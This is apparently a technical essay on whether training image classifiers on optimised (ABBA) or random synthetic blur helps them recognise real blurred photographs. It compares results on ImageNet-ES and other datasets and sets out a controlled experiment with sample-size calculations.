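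Another ResNet-50 in the table was trained on motion blur, noise, contrast changes and image compression. It kept 72.7% accuracy on ImageNet and reached 33.6% on flawed photographs, still 3.5 points below the ordinary network. None of these blurs was optimised, but a test of ABBA training needs this type of control, provided the training data still includes sharp pictures.

Newer networks lose less accuracy to blur, even without training against it. The best one on this set, VOLO, got 56.9% of the blurred photographs right and 59.7% of the unflawed ones. ConvNeXt, which trained on more pictures, got 52.7% and 56.0%. So any benefit researchers measure from training ResNet-50 or Inception-ResNet-v2 on optimised blur may be smaller for a newer network, which has less to gain.

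### Photographs with controlled camera settings

Neither collection includes a sharp photograph of the same scene, so the effect of blur can't be separated from whatever else makes a picture hard to recognise. *Unexplored Faces of Robustness and Out-of-Distribution* (Baek, Park and colleagues, 2024) avoids this problem with ImageNet-ES, a dataset made by displaying 2,000 ImageNet pictures on a large screen in a dark room and photographing each one many times under different lighting and camera settings. The test set uses shutter times of 1/4, 1/60 and 1/1000 of a second, three apertures and three levels of ISO, the sensor's sensitivity to light.

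A slow shutter and a wide aperture, which usually cause motion and defocus blur, can add little of either here because the camera is photographing a still picture on a flat screen. Nothing moves during the exposure, so a longer one mainly makes the photograph brighter. Nothing on the screen is much nearer or farther than the rest, so a wide aperture leaves little out of focus. Any blur already in the displayed picture remains. The set therefore mostly tests brightness, contrast and noise.

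It is still useful as a warning about synthetic tests. The experimenters fine-tuned ResNet-50 in several ways and measured these accuracies in per cent:

| Fine-tuning | ImageNet | ImageNet-C | ImageNet-ES |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cropping, resizing and flipping only | 85.8 | 51.0 | 49.6 |
| With simple colour changes | 85.8 | 51.7 | 50.4 |
| With colour changes, DeepAugment and AugMix | 85.5 | 57.4 | 49.1 |
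| First row, with half the pictures from the camera | 86.0 | 51.8 | 55.8 |

Training with DeepAugment and AugMix raised scores by 5.7 points on ImageNet-C but lowered them by 1.3 points on the photographs in ImageNet-ES. Replacing half of the training pictures with photographs from the same set-up raised the ImageNet-ES score by 6.2 points, with no loss on the original pictures. The test used different pictures and settings from the training photographs but the same room and screen, so some of this gain may be lost with other equipment.

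Another comparison by Baek and colleagues suggests instead that augmentation helps. A ResNet-50 trained with DeepAugment and AugMix reached 61.4% over all the manual settings, against 50.2% for an ordinary one. According to their table, though, the better network had also been pretrained on ImageNet-21K, so the augmentations may not explain the gain. The fine-tuning test is more direct, but it started from only 1,000 pictures, while these methods normally use a million.

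*Adaptive Camera Sensor for Vision Models* (2025) introduced ImageNet-ES Diverse, a newer set of 192,000 photographs that uses printed pictures instead of a screen. According to *Measurement Plasticity* (2025), it has six kinds of lighting instead of two, and the same three shutter speeds and apertures as the earlier test set. Prints reflect the room's light as ordinary objects do, but they are as flat and still as a screen. Either set-up would test real blur if a motor turned the camera during the exposure or the camera were deliberately misfocused.

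### Separating shake from focus errors

None of these collections has separate results for camera shake and focus errors, but the Flickr comparison offers a rough clue that its photographs include both. On synthetic blur, AugMix did 5 points better than DeepAugment on motion blur and 4 points worse on defocus blur. AugMix should therefore have had a clear lead on the photographs if nearly all of them showed camera shake, and DeepAugment should have if nearly all were out of focus. Their error rates were almost equal, at 54.4% for AugMix and 54.2% for DeepAugment.

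This would fit almost any mixture of shake and focus errors, including an even one, because gains on photographs are less than half as large as on synthetic blur and the sampling error is more than a point.

Researchers could instead sort the existing photographs by hand, using small highlights such as street lamps or reflections on metal. A highlight becomes a streak when the camera moves and a disc when the lens is out of focus. If the highlights on the subject are streaks and those in the background are points, the subject moved. Many photographs have no such highlight, but even a few hundred with clear labels would be more informative than a guess from the averages. Separate labels for motion and defocus matter particularly for ABBA, because its training images contain no defocus blur.

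### Would a worst-case search help on photographs?

The main argument for searching for harmful blurs is that random ones seldom hit a network's weak points, so most of the training goes on blurs the network already handles. Some harmful blurs also have ordinary physical causes, such as a vibrating camera or a hand that pauses and then jerks. The usual training images, made by averaging frames with equal weights, may contain few such movements, so a search over uneven weights could cover real blurs that those images miss.

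Even if training on adversarial blur helps with real blur, average accuracy on photographs may not show it. Suppose 2% of real blurs fool the classifier, and training raises accuracy on those from 0% to 60%. Average accuracy then rises by 1.2 points, and a loss of 1.3 points on the other 98% would more than cancel that gain. Rare failures matter more in a system that takes many pictures. If each of 30 separate photographs has a 2% chance of such a blur, there is a 45% chance that at least one of them has it. A fair test of this training therefore needs several blurred photographs of each object and a count of how often the classifier fails on at least one of them.

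The argument against optimising the blur is that the optimiser selects whatever harms the network, and cameras may never produce much of it. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that their optimised kernels may not exist in the real world. A network trained on ABBA images may learn to handle abrupt changes in kernel weights and fringes around objects, but become worse at handling ordinary blur.

The deblurring network DeblurGAN-v2 became worse at removing evenly weighted blur after Guo and colleagues retrained it on ABBA images. Yet their classifier improved by 20 points on ImageNet-C's motion blur after similar training. The results may differ because DeblurGAN-v2 had already trained on ordinary motion blur, so retraining could weaken what it had learned, whereas the classifier had seen only sharp pictures. If so, a classifier that already trains on random blur could gain little from ABBA images,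 or even get worse.

Restricting the search to blurs that cameras can make would answer most of this objection, but worst-case training would still lower accuracy on sharp pictures. Searching over realistic blurs seems reasonable in principle, while the case for searching ABBA's full set of kernels is weaker. None of these studies both trains a classifier on optimised blur and tests it on blur from a camera, so neither approach has direct support from photographs.

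### An experiment that would settle the question

A decisive experiment would train the same network several times on the same sharp pictures, changing only the set of pictures added to them. The added sets would be the same size, and every training run would be the same length.

| Added pictures | What the comparison would reveal |
|---|---|
| More sharp pictures | The effect of extra training alone |
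| Random synthetic blur | The benefit of ordinary augmentation |
| ABBA blur | The benefit of an unrestricted search |
| ABBA blur, with kernels swapped between pictures | Whether the blur has to suit the picture |
| The worst of several realistic blurs | The benefit of a restricted search |
| Photographs with real blur | How much the synthetic versions miss |

For the swapped version, the experimenters would optimise a blur for each picture and then apply it to a different one. The network would train on the same kernels and shifts as in ABBA training, so the blur would be equally long and uneven. Any difference in results from ABBA training would come from matching the blur to the picture. The random blurs should also spread light about as far as ABBA's do, or the comparison would partly measure blur strength.

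To simulate realistic camera shake, the experimenters could record a few thousand hand movements with a phone's motion sensors. During training, they would blur each picture with ten of these movements and keep the one that raised the loss most, so every kernel would come from a real movement. For focus errors, they would use a physical lens model to try ten focus distances on pictures with measured depth. Both simulations should average light rather than stored pixel values and then add sensor noise, because photographed blur differs from simulated blur in these respects.

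Searching for adversarial blur takes more computing time than applying random blur, so one further run should give random blur the same computing time as the search. Five training runs of each version, from different random starts, would show how much the results vary by chance. The experimenters should also fix the blur strength and the share of blurred pictures beforehand, or choose them using photographs kept out of the final test.

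#### The test photographs

The test needs real objects from ImageNet categories, in scenes with some depth. Two cameras behind a beam splitter, as Rim and colleagues used for RealBlur, would take a sharp and a blurred photograph of each scene at the same time. The sharp photograph shows whether the network recognises the object without blur, so the difference in accuracy between the sharp and blurred photographs measures how much the blur hurts recognition.

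Each scene would appear under three conditions:

- a hand-held camera with correct focus
- a camera on a tripod with the focus set too near or too far
- a hand-held camera with wrong focus

Photographing each scene several times under each condition would let the experimenters measure both the average accuracy and the share of scenes on which the network fails at least once. They should also ask people to name the objects in the blurred photographs, and report results separately for the objects that nobody can recognise.

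The number of scenes depends on how often two networks disagree. Suppose that, on 15% of blurred photographs, exactly one of two networks is right. To have an 80% chance of detecting a 2-point difference at the usual 5% significance level, the experimenters would need about

$$n = 0.15 \times \left(\frac{1.96+0.84}{0.02}\right)^2 \approx 2{,}900$$

different scenes. Further exposures of one scene add less information than new scenes do. On the same assumptions, the 1,000 photographs in Real Blurry Images can reliably reveal only differences of about 3.4 points.

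Photographing 2,900 scenes with real depth is a lot of work. Photographing prints instead would reduce the work for camera shake, because turning the camera blurs a flat print and a deep scene in much the same way. Tests of focus errors need scenes with real depth if they include sharp subjects against blurred backgrounds, or blurred subjects against sharp backgrounds.

#### What the results would mean

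If ABBA training beat training with random blur on the hand-held photographs, but the version with swapped kernels did equally well, the benefit would come from the variety of the kernels. A fixed library of harmful kernels could then replace the search. If only the matched kernels helped, the search would be worth its computing time.

If a restricted search did better than ABBA, that would suggest that training on unrealistic kernels is wasteful. If random blur did as well as either method on both average and worst-case accuracy, there would be no reason to optimise blur for ordinary photography, although it might still be worth doing against an attacker. The tripod photographs would show whether training on movement helps with focus errors, which Guo and colleagues' test couldn't show.

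#### A cheaper first test

Researchers could get a partial answer without taking new photographs. They could use the published ABBA code to blur 200,000 training pictures, make a second set with random shifts and weights and a third with swapped kernels, and train one ResNet-50 on each. They could then test the three models on Real Blurry Images and the 2,528 blurred photographs in VizWiz-Classification. This wouldn't separate shake from focus errors, and it could miss a small benefit. But the two test sets together should be large enough to detect a gain even a third the size of ABBA's 20-point gain on synthetic motion blur.
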